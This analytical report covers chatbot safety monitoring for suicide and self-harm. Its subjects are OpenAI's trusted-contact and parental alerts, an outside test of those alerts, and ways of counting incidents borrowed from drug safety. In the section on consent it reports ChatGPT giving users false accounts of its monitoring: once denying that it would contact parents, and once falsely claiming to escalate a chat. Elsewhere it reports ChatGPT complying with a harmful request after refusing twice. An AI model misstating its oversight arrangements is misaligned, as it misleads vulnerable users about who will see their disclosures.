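An investigation hosted by the Pulitzer Center describes a small OpenAI team that had millions of messages to search. A woman whom the article calls Sarah used to feel that she was reading people's diaries for a living. According to the headline, the team read the darkest chats too late to help, which would be expected with so few people and so many messages.

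Suppose the team had 50 full-time reviewers. They could read 24,000 conversations a week, or 2% of the 1.2 million, so software would have to screen out the other 98%. Suppose also that 12,000 of the 1.2 million people were in immediate danger. Reviewing conversations at random would reach about 240 of them. If software ranked the conversations well enough that the 24,000 included those of 80% of the people in immediate danger, reviewers would reach 9,600 of them and miss the other 2,400.

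Triage has to estimate urgency, which is harder than detecting that a conversation is about suicide. A person with intent and a plan for tonight should come before someone with a long-standing passive wish to be dead, even if the second person has written much more about it. Triage also has to be quick. The 50 reviewers could keep up with 24,000 conversations only if these arrived at a steady rate. If a third more than usual arrived for six hours, and the team took them in order of arrival, the last person would wait two hours. A developer that promises review within an hour therefore needs spare reviewers or a way to move the most urgent cases to the front.

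### Trusted Contact and parental alerts

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users nominate one adult, such as a friend or relative, as a trusted contact (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The contact must accept the invitation within a week. If monitoring software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation.

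A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and OpenAI tries to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. The message gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes no details or transcripts from the chat. In its guidance, OpenAI tells contacts that they "are not expected to act as a counselor" or as the person's only source of help.

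Warning the user makes the system more honest. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review for this purpose only if the user has received the warning. But users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who does not want to be stopped can prevent later notices. The contact may also be asleep or not know what to do. OpenAI's announcement cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. This guidance is a reason to try the feature, but it does not show that a message from a company has the same effect as a friendship.

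Requiring people to sign up also greatly reduces the number of reviews. If 1% of the 1.2 million people at risk each week had nominated a trusted contact, 25 full-time reviewers could read all their conversations. No one would be notified about the other 99%, including people too isolated to have anyone to nominate.

Parental alerts work in a similar way, except that they are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a small team that looks for signs of acute distress in prompts the software has flagged. Parents cannot read the conversations. On the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Torney and Radesky published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They asked how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system failed to send one, and warned that unreliable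 alerts could give parents false confidence.

### A test in which the alerts failed

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested how much a teenager has to disclose before a parent gets an alert. It created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account. Testers then played four invented teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who self-injured and two with eating disorders. The chats lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them contained explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert.

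In weeks of separate testing, the institute received four alerts. Two came from an account on which testers ran 990 prompts before the August launch, one arriving three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. The other two came from a different account with 450 prompts after the launch, and both arrived within an hour of testing on those topics. Neither of these showed when the conversation took place, and no more followed even though the testers kept making such disclosures. By comparison, the institute found that some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

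OpenAI objected that parental controls take time to activate and that most of the testing might have ended before activation was complete, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours, and it updated a help article to say so. The institute checked its new accounts, found that some had been linked for longer than that, and stood by its conclusions. The institute receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

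The objection weakens the test but does not fully refute it. The institute did not publish how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If there were only four, the lack of alerts would still be compatible with a system that sends an alert in about half of such cases. But a parent who links an account during a crisis and does not know about the delay could easily take the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no danger.

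The institute also concluded that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one disclosure. That is possible, but all four alerts came from paid accounts and the new accounts were free, so the type of account or the linking delay could also explain the result. A better test would link every account a day in advance and compare free and paid accounts, with and without such a history. OpenAI could settle the matter faster by publishing how often and how quickly its own test disclosures lead to an alert.

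When Common Sense Media tested chatbots in 2025, Meta replied that it had introduced important safety updates since the tests. Companies can make that objection to almost any outside test of a product that changes every few weeks. The objection is convincing only if the company repeats the test on the new version and publishes the result.

### Whether developers have a duty to intervene

Arguments for a duty often start with the duties of therapists. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) discusses the woman who confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, and argues that a human therapist would have had to report her as a danger to herself. LAist describes a narrower duty, under which therapists do not always have to report self-harm but must intervene if a client is at immediate risk. Intervening does not always mean telling someone else, since a therapist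 can ask about intent, agree a safety plan or arrange to see the client the next day.

A chatbot can ask the same questions as a therapist, but its developer usually has no relationship with the user, may not know where they are and can judge their state only from text. These limits weaken the case for giving the developer all of a therapist's duties, but the developer should still do what it can, particularly if the person has told no one else.

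The main argument against alerting others without permission is that people would stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. Suppose that such a policy led to alerts for the 9,600 people a week in the earlier example, but that 10% of the 1.2 million at risk stopped writing about suicide as a result. For each alert, 12 or 13 people would then lose any benefit they had been getting from the chatbot's replies. The policy could still be right if alerts often saved lives and the replies did little, but a developer would need evidence of both. The developer would also have to count the people it alarmed or exposed by mistake.

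Asking for consent beforehand avoids much of this conflict. People who are well can choose a friend to be told if they become suicidal, much as patients name an emergency contact in a safety plan. This respects their autonomy better than having a stranger decide during the crisis.

Users can consent only if they know what will happen, and the chatbot itself may misinform them. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact parents, although parental notifications were on. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes the opposite error in a case of delusions, where ChatGPT falsely told a man that it was escalating his conversation for review by OpenAI. The model may have no accurate information about how its conversations are monitored. When a developer changes its alert rules, it also has to update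 what the model tells people about them.

Parents are responsible for their teenage children, which is a reason to alert the parents without the teenager's agreement. But one of the institute's invented characters, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote that contacting him would put her in danger. The institute treated the lack of an alert as a failure. In a real case like hers, alerting the father could do more harm than staying silent, and reviewers would need someone else to contact.

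Calling the police is a last resort. When OpenAI launched parental alerts, it was still working out when to contact emergency services, for instance if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent (*Introducing parental controls*). A police visit can bring help quickly to someone who is alone, but it can also frighten a person in crisis, and it may confirm the fear of forced hospitalisation that keeps many people from disclosing. Officers can also end up at the home of someone who was writing fiction.

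OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from self-harm. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For self-harm, the document describes crisis resources, encouragement to seek help and notices to parents.

A suicidal person can still take part in decisions about their own safety, whereas the potential victim of violence has not agreed to the risk and usually does not know about it. This is a better reason for treating the two cases differently than privacy, which OpenAI cited in 2025. Privacy cannot fully explain the difference, since a conversation about hurting someone else is just as private. The better reason justifies trying consent and persuasion first with a suicidal person, but it is less convincing when that person is in immediate danger and has stopped responding,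 because there may be no time left to persuade them.

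## Turning conversations into cases that can be counted

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate that chatbots in the United States answered badly in about 4 million conversations involving self-harm in 2025. They also count four people harmed in individual cases that reached the news. Because the number of cases depends on which event is counted, a developer has to choose an event before it can say whether an update made things better or worse.

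### Choosing an event

The table lists five candidate events from least to most severe. Its last column applies an international drug-safety guideline, under which an event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, requires hospital care or meets other criteria listed in *Nature and prevalence of adverse drug reaction of antiretroviral medications*.

| Event | What it takes to identify one | Serious for a medicine? |
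|---|---|---|
| Undesired response | The reply and the developer's policy | No |
| Missed self-harm signal | A second check on the conversation | No |
| Method information given | The reply and a clinical judgement of it | Not without an injury |
| Suicide attempt | A medical record or the person's account | Yes, if it threatens life or needs hospital care |
| Death | A death record linked to a user account | Yes |

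The top three rows describe what the chatbot did, and the bottom two describe what happened to a person. Someone can die after a chatbot has answered well throughout, and most bad answers probably lead to no injury. AI laws use different criteria for what must be reported. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the California and New York laws on frontier developers cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, so neither would probably require a developer to report one user's suicide.

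Each row also leaves room for choice in what to count. If a developer tightens its policy, it will record more undesired responses even if the answers stay the same. In the Ash audit, the classifier missed 80 self-harm signals, but the product as a whole missed only three. Testers can question a chatbot to see whether it gives method information, but the answers may differ between the programming interface and the consumer app, which is why *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Users' accounts give another count. In a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to self-harm. If the sample was representative, that would be millions of teenagers, although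 they and a clinician may disagree about what counts as encouragement.

Drug trials had similar trouble with suicidal events and adopted a shared coding scheme, the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that psychiatric trials use an assessment that maps onto it, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*. When a record fits several categories, coders enter only the most severe. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* ranks death first, then non-fatal attempts, preparatory behaviour and ideation. Researchers can still get different totals from the same records, depending on how they define an attempt. *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor* used a broad definition that included preparatory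 acts and a narrow one that excluded them.

A rule like this would help with chatbots, because one log can contain several events. The woman who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts left a log of nearly 1,800 pages, which NPR obtained from her family. ChatGPT recognised her disclosure and gave her the 988 number, so a count of missed self-harm signals might leave her out. It also complied with a harmful request it had refused twice, presumably an undesired response. A count of deaths linked to chatbots includes her only because a friend found the log months later.

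The developer also has to decide whether to count messages, conversations or people. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds over days or weeks rather than appearing at a single tipping point. If so, counting bad messages would miss a slow decline in which no single reply broke the policy. Counting people, and recording each person's most severe event in a fixed period, would fit such cases better, but the developer would have to link each user's conversations.

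### How many deaths to expect

Death is the least ambiguous event, but a count of deaths is meaningless without the number to expect anyway. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 727,000 suicides worldwide for 2021, in WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021*. The rate, adjusted for age, was 8.9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, 800 million users would include

800,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 71,200 suicides a year,

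or about 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. With a billion users the figure is about 1,700. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reached a similar number in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that 10% of these people used ChatGPT, and got 1,500.

The estimate is rough because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. Regional suicide rates in 2021 ranged from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to UN News (2025). Applying those rates to 800 million users would give about 600 to 1,800 deaths a week. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* says there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult death, so those users might make 28,000 or more attempts a week.

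A death soon after chatbot use is therefore weak evidence that the use contributed to it. A weekly user has used the chatbot in the past week, so most of these 1,400 deaths would follow recent use. Some of those who died would also have written to it about suicide, since many people at risk do.

Quite large effects can also be lost in the background suicide rate. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, there would be about 14 more or fewer deaths a week, or some 700 a year. But the world rate fell by about 1% on its own between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), so nobody could identify the chatbot's contribution from those totals.

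### Causation in a single case

To show that a chatbot caused one death, an investigator would have to know what the person would have done without it. The mother of the woman in NPR's report believes that without ChatGPT her daughter would have opened up to other people and might be alive. The daughter might also have told no one. An investigator can't tell which would have happened from the log, which records what she wrote and what ChatGPT answered.

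People also read the same log differently. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. According to PolitiFact, their lawyer alleges that the chatbot gave instructions, while OpenAI says the lawsuit quotes selectively and that ChatGPT pointed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the referrals would not make up for even one dangerous answer. Such an answer would still not prove that the outcome would have been different without it.

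Drug safety has formal scales for judging whether a medicine caused one patient's reaction. A 2008 review found 34 such methods, and experts do not agree on the best, as *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* notes. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* examined ten that combine five main criteria:

- whether the timing is plausible
- whether earlier reports describe the same reaction
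- whether something else could explain it
- whether the patient improved after stopping the drug
- whether the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again.

Chat logs are good evidence of timing because every message is timestamped. Earlier reports exist too, though many come from lawsuits and the press. The other criteria are harder to apply. Depression, illness or loss could explain almost any suicide. After a death, nobody can observe what effect stopping use would have had, and deliberately exposing a survivor to the same conversations again would be indefensible. The Naranjo scale, a common set of ten scored questions, also covers whether a larger dose made the reaction worse. For a chatbot, the dose might be hours of use, but distressed people may use chatbots more because they are distressed. In a long-term study cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent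 Mental Health*, depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

Another common scale, the WHO-UMC system, has six categories, from "certain" to "unassessable". *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* explains that a reaction is "probable" if the timing is reasonable and nothing else explains it, and only "possible" if something else might. Few suicides would be rated higher than "possible". Ozcosar, Köse and Kulacaoğlu Öztürk (2026), in *From Digital Companion to Suicide Facilitator*, describe a 27-year-old man who made his first suicide attempt two weeks after a ten-day conversation with Gemini. Clinicians verified the attempt, which makes this better evidence than most press reports. But he also had recurrent major depression, so the case would still be rated "possible".

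Developers should keep cases rated "possible" and look for patterns among them, because that rating doesn't rule out a causal link. UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which developed the rating system in consultation with WHO's drug-monitoring programme, typically needs more than one report to identify a safety signal. UMC judges a series of cases by broader criteria for causation.

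### What logs and comparison groups add

A complete log can show whether someone already had a plan when they started writing, whether the chatbot introduced an idea or repeated the user's, and whether the person's state changed after a particular reply. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reviewed the logs of 19 people by hand. Journalists had already corroborated the events described in some of these cases. Because the researchers recruited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, the logs can suggest how harm develops but not how often it does.

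Comparison groups can show whether an event is more common than it would have been without the treatment. *Suicidality and divalproex sodium* describes how a drug company followed the FDA's instructions for counting suicidal events across trials with 1,327 people on divalproex, an epilepsy and mood drug, and 992 on placebo. The company counted events only if they happened during blinded treatment, within a day of stopping, or on the first day of tapering off. This time limit kept the analysts from choosing a convenient window afterwards, and the placebo group showed the background rate.

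A developer could do something similar by giving an update to a random half of its users first. The two groups would then have the same background rate, apart from chance. But even a huge comparison could miss a substantial rise in suicides. With 50 million users in each group for four weeks, and a rate of 8.9 per 100,000 a year, each group would have about 342 suicides. The update would have to raise the rate by more than a fifth for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The developer would also need death records for 100 million people.

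Undesired responses are common enough to compare in this way, and so are later self-harm signals from the same users. Fewer later signals would not necessarily mean that users are safer, because people might disclose less to a version they trust less. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), who work for the helpline Crisis Text Line, write in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that it is still unknown whether chatbots raise or lower young people's suicide risk. They want studies that follow young users over time.

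### What incident databases hold

Outsiders without access to logs depend mostly on the news. Volunteers submit material, mainly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of articles. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents, while the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

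A language model found only two entries from 2024 and 12 from 2025 in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that encouraged self-harm in the United States or failed to discourage it. The two from 2024 were individual suicides. The 12 from 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite stories, which describe a general pattern. The model also estimated how many people or conversations each entry involved. Its estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

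Two composite stories accounted for almost all of that increase. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal ideation. Those users were at risk, but OpenAI did not say that ChatGPT had failed all of them. The count therefore rose because OpenAI published a figure, and a developer that published nothing would have looked safer.

Duplicates distort the OECD monitor's counts more. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news when the family sues can become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with four people harmed.

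Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) found the same repetition in press coverage. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, they traced 71 articles to 36 cases. Of the 61 reports with complete coding, 35 (57%) had a suicide death as the outcome, but this percentage reflects coverage, since a death reported by several outlets counts several times. Only one of the 61 cited police or medical documents, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. News reports can alert a developer to a kind of failure it had not considered, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

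### Separating harm from exposure

Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred. If reports double while use triples, each use has become less risky, provided that people report the same share of cases. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating the two trends. It begins with a "monitoring question" in four parts, abbreviated SORT. Their self-harm question fills them in as follows:

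- **Subject**, who or what is at risk: conversations between US users and chatbots.
- **Opportunity**, what exposes them to the harm: the user seeks support over suicidal ideation or self-harm.
- **Risk event**, the harm to count: the chatbot encourages the ideation or self-harm, or fails to discourage it.
- **Timeframe**: a calendar year, here 2024 and then 2025.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, using direct measurements if they exist, combinations of partial sources if they don't, and expert judgement as a last resort. If experts cannot agree on a range narrower than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The trends in harm and exposure together give one of four trajectories.

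| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

For the self-harm question, the researchers combined partial sources. They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users a week to all these users, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They assumed, based on OpenAI's test results, that about 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying these shares by the number of conversations gave about 2.4 million undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

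Exposure therefore tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7. Harm per use changed by a factor of 1.7/3, or about 0.57 (the paper mistakenly prints the fraction as 3/1.7), so it fell by a little over 40%. This result counts as "mitigating", even though the total number of bad answers rose.

A simulation then allowed for error, with harm estimates that could plausibly be half or double the true figure and exposure estimates that could be off by a factor of 1.5. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. These weights are more cautious than plain probabilities. They imply that harm per use fell in about 82% of the simulated outcomes and rose in about 14%, but the method treats only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable and divides it among the trajectories.

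### How far the "mitigating" result holds

The two estimates are less separate than they are meant to be, because the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate. Dividing the harm estimate by the exposure estimate cancels out the number of conversations, except for its effect on how much each month counts. This leaves the assumed fall in the failure rate, from 60% in 2024 to an average of 33% in 2025, so the classification depends on OpenAI's test scores.

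OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". So 4 million is probably much too high a count of undesired responses. If the real failure rates were a tenth of those in the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The ratio between the years would stay the same, as long as failure rates in ordinary use fell in the same proportion as those in the tests.

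OpenAI estimated that its updates after August 2025 cut the rate of non-compliant answers about self-harm by 65% in actual use, which gives some support to the 60% cut that Mengesha and colleagues assumed between September and October. But most of the fall in their yearly average comes from the earlier switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5, for which OpenAI gave no figure from actual use. When clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations, they found 52% fewer undesired ones from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, while the paper's assumptions imply a cut of 87%.

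If the clinicians' figure is right and none of the improvement came before October, harm per use in 2025 would be about 0.81 times its 2024 level. With the paper's margins of error, "mitigating" would then get a weight of only about 18%, and "unclassifiable" about 72%.

Extending the figures to all chatbots is riskier still. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years and that Google had published no comparable data for Gemini. If other chatbots had failed at 2.3 times ChatGPT's 2024 rate and had not improved, the shift of users towards them would have cancelled ChatGPT's gains.

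The inputs also do not quite match the question. The question covers anyone seeking support over suicidal ideation or self-harm, a larger group than OpenAI's 0.15%. OpenAI counts any answer that falls short of its policy as undesired, a much broader category than answers that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it.

There is strong evidence that exposure grew, since the growth would disappear only if the share of users having these conversations had fallen by two-thirds. The evidence also supports an improvement in ChatGPT's responses to difficult conversations, although the size of that improvement is uncertain. The number of undesired responses probably rose between the two years, because with three times as many conversations, it would have fallen only if the failure rate had dropped by more than two-thirds. For chatbots as a whole, there is too little evidence to say whether individual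 conversations became safer.

A calendar year is too long a timeframe even for ChatGPT. Under the paper's assumptions, undesired responses fell from about 650,000 in July 2025 to about 130,000 in December, while the yearly total still rose. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect changes within a period.

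## How drug safety finds and reports new harms

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, developed after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960. The World Health Organization responded in 1968 with a programme through which countries share reports of individual cases, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) from CIOMS, an international council of medical science bodies. CIOMS later helped to standardise these case reports.

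The current standard comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The US version is FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has applied the same standard since 18 March 2026. FDA's guidance is not binding, but the US regulation on the same subject is. The government's online code of regulations (eCFR) publishes it as *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. According to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, new medicines laws will replace the European Union's current rules starting in 2028.

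### One report, step by step

Suppose a doctor tells a drug company that a 34-year-old woman went into hospital after a suicide attempt, three weeks after starting a new medicine. The company first checks that it has a valid case, which requires an adverse event, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. A person is identifiable if there is enough information to show that they exist, so the woman's age or sex is sufficient. A remark that a few patients felt suicidal is not a valid case until the company can link an event to a specific patient. Under the US regulation, the company sends the FDA a code in place of the patient's name.

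The hospital stay makes the report serious. A death or an immediate danger to life would too, but an event that could have killed the patient only if it had been more severe would not. Companies can also use medical judgement to classify an event as serious, for example if the patient needed urgent treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes. Someone with a suicide plan who got intensive care at home might qualify on that ground. Suicidal thoughts that pass without treatment are harder to classify.

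A suicide attempt can be reported without proof that the medicine caused it. When a doctor or patient reports a case to a company unprompted, FDA assumes they suspect the drug, even if they do not say so. Submitting a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm, and the company may still deny that it did. Without this protection, companies would have a strong reason not to look for cases.

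The company must also decide whether the event was expected. An event is expected if it already appears in the reference safety information, the document that lists a medicine's known reactions, whether or not a pharmacologist could have predicted it. For urgent reports on a marketed medicine, this document is the local product label. For periodic reports, it is the company's own core safety information, according to EMA's definitions. In clinical trials, it is usually a section of the investigator's brochure.

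A partial match with the label does not make a reaction expected. If the label lists suicidal ideation, a suicide attempt is still unexpected because it is more severe. A death is unexpected unless the label states that the reaction can be fatal. A reaction that the label mentions only for the drug's class is not automatically expected. If a company is unsure, it should treat the event as unexpected.

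If the new medicine's label does not mention suicidal behaviour, the woman's case is both serious and unexpected. The company then has 15 calendar days to send an expedited report. This period starts when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information for a valid case. The US report includes the dose, treatment dates, lot number, other medicines and whether the problem stopped after the patient stopped the drug. The company must also investigate promptly and send any new information within 15 days of receiving it.

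The EU does not use expectedness to set deadlines for marketed medicines (EMA, *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A*, 2025). The table compares EU and US deadlines.

| Report on a marketed medicine | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious but expected | In the next periodic report | 15 days |
| Not serious | In the next periodic report | 90 days |
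| Periodic report | Every quarter for three years after approval, then yearly | Usually every six months for two years on the market, yearly for two more, then every three years |

In EU clinical trials, the deadline for reporting a reaction depends partly on whether the reaction was expected. Sponsors have seven days to report an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. EMA now emails companies a monthly list of the reports they submitted late.

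In a European periodic report, the company reviews all the evidence and judges whether the medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks. EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* explains that a company normally writes one report for all its products with the same active substance, even if it sells them under different names. The company must also say whether the product information needs to change, and regulators may then require a new warning or further studies. Companies cannot hold urgent findings until the next scheduled report. MHRA's *Periodic Safety Update Reports (PSURs) for medicinal products* tells them to notify the regulator of significant new information separately.

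Suppose the regulator adds suicide attempts to the drug's label. In the US, the next report like the woman's then counts as expected, and FDA may not receive it until a periodic report months later. This spares FDA many urgent reports about a harm it already knows about. But if the attempts become more frequent, the individual reports arrive too late to give an early warning. EMA's definition of a safety signal therefore includes new aspects of a known association, such as a change in frequency or severity. A chatbot developer faces the same problem when it has to decide whether a risk known from one model version also counts as known for the next.

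### Identified risks, potential risks and missing information

A risk management plan describes what a company knows about a medicine's safety, how it will learn more, how it will reduce the risks and how it will check that its measures work. The plan sorts the important safety concerns into three lists. The table gives simplified EMA definitions, with an illustration for chatbots.

| List | What belongs there | Example for a medicine | Possible entry for a chatbot |
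|---|---|---|---|
| Identified risks | Harms with adequate evidence of a link to the product | An allergic reaction confirmed by many well-documented reports | Worse answers about self-harm in very long conversations |
| Potential risks | Harms with some basis for suspicion but no confirmation | A reaction known only from similar medicines | More suicide attempts among heavy users |
| Missing information | Gaps in knowledge that could matter clinically | Safety in pregnancy | Effects on people with psychosis |

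A safety signal that comes only from spontaneous reports normally counts as a potential risk. It can become an identified risk if a trial or a good observational study supports it, or if many well-documented reports support it with plausible timing and a plausible biological explanation. A company can close a signal as refuted if further assessment does not establish a causal link.

The list of missing information would be particularly useful for chatbots. A developer that publishes only test results can lead readers to think it found no problem in a group of users it never studied. If it had to list such gaps and its plan to fill them, outsiders could see which questions remained open. The list of potential risks would also let a developer act on a suspicion before anyone had proved that its product caused a death.

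### Comparing reports without a denominator

A regulator may have thousands of reports about a medicine without knowing how many people took it. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) gets around this by comparing the medicine's reports with those about other medicines:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)].

Here a is the number of reports about the medicine that mention the event of interest, and b is the number that do not. For all other medicines in the database, c and d are the corresponding numbers. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports on one medicine mention suicidal behaviour, against 500 of 50,000 reports on the others. Then

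PRR = (40 / 1,000) / (500 / 50,000) = 0.04 / 0.01 = 4.

Suicidal behaviour therefore makes up four times as large a share of reports on this medicine as of reports on the others. Evans, Waller and Davis, who set out the method in 2001, looked for a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases and a statistical test showing that chance was an unlikely explanation. The example easily meets these criteria, and the 95% confidence interval for its ratio is about 2.9 to 5.5.

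This does not mean that the medicine quadruples the risk. The formula uses only counts of reports, and people don't report most reactions. The ratio also depends on how often they report other problems with the medicine. If the medicine had the same 40 reports of suicidal behaviour but only 460 about anything else, the PRR would be 8, with no change in the number of suicidal events. A high PRR is a reason to investigate using other data.

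Publicity can inflate the ratio quickly. Suppose a news story prompts people to send in 40 more reports of suicidal behaviour. The medicine now has 80 such reports out of 1,040, and its PRR rises to 7.7 even though the behaviour is no more frequent. FDA calls this stimulated reporting and lists media coverage and litigation as possible causes. It still treats the reports as spontaneous, so they count towards the total.

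Publicity about one product can also hide a problem with another. If a lawsuit led to 1,000 extra reports of suicidal behaviour about a competing medicine, the PRR in the original example would fall from 4 to about 1.4. This would be a serious problem for chatbots, because news coverage concentrates on a few famous cases. Reports about ChatGPT could make a little-known companion app look safe by comparison.

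Even complete reporting would not remove confounding, which occurs when something else affects both who uses a product and who comes to harm. People take antidepressants because they are depressed, and depression itself raises the risk of suicide. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* puts the suicide rate at about three times that of the general population among patients with less severe depression, and about 20 times among those with severe depression, most of them in hospital.

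People at risk may seek out chatbots for similar reasons. Suppose depression triples a person's risk of suicide, and that 30% of a chatbot's users are depressed, compared with 10% of people who do not use it. If the chatbot has no effect at all, the ratio of the two groups' suicide rates is

(0.3 × 3 + 0.7) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 1.6 / 1.2 ≈ 1.33.

Users would therefore die by suicide a third more often than non-users. Comparing products that attract similar people reduces the distortion. *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium* takes this approach with reports from 2017 to 2023 in the FDA's database. But doctors may still give certain antidepressants to the patients they worry about most, and people in crisis may prefer one chatbot to another.

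### Antidepressants and the 2004 warning

Suicidality, meaning suicidal thoughts and behaviour, has been a suspected side effect of several medicines. In the best-known case, an analysis of trials of the antidepressant paroxetine led the FDA to combine 24 antidepressant trials in about 4,400 children and adolescents with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or other conditions. *Suicide in pediatrics* reports that about 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. None of the participants died by suicide.

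Because the trials assigned the drug at random, depression could not explain the difference between the groups. Pooling the trials also provided enough cases to compare, which single trials usually lack. But by the rule of three, seeing no deaths among 4,400 patients is still compatible with a risk of up to about 7 in 10,000 over the length of a trial. The trials had also typically excluded suicidal patients, so they provided little evidence about the young people doctors worried about most.

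Companies had used different labels for similar acts, so the FDA asked researchers at Columbia University to organise a new classification, which became the Columbia coding scheme that psychiatric trials later adopted. Experts read descriptions of the events without knowing which patients had taken the drug, because a reviewer who suspects a drug may be quicker to call an ambiguous injury a suicide attempt. For the same reason, clinicians who compare two versions of a chatbot should not know which version wrote the replies.

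Even after coding, the cause of the increase was unclear. The 4% and 2% came from events that investigators had recorded as side effects, but questionnaires that asked patients about suicidal thoughts during the same trials did not show a similar increase. The drugs may have made some patients suicidal, or they may have made patients more willing to talk about thoughts they already had. A rise in self-harm signals after a chatbot update would be ambiguous in the same way.

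On 15 October 2004, the FDA ordered companies to add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. It recommended close monitoring of young patients, especially in the first months and after a dose change. Ideally, a clinician would see the patient every week for four weeks, every other week for the next four, and again at 12 weeks. Closer monitoring after a change also makes sense for chatbot updates.

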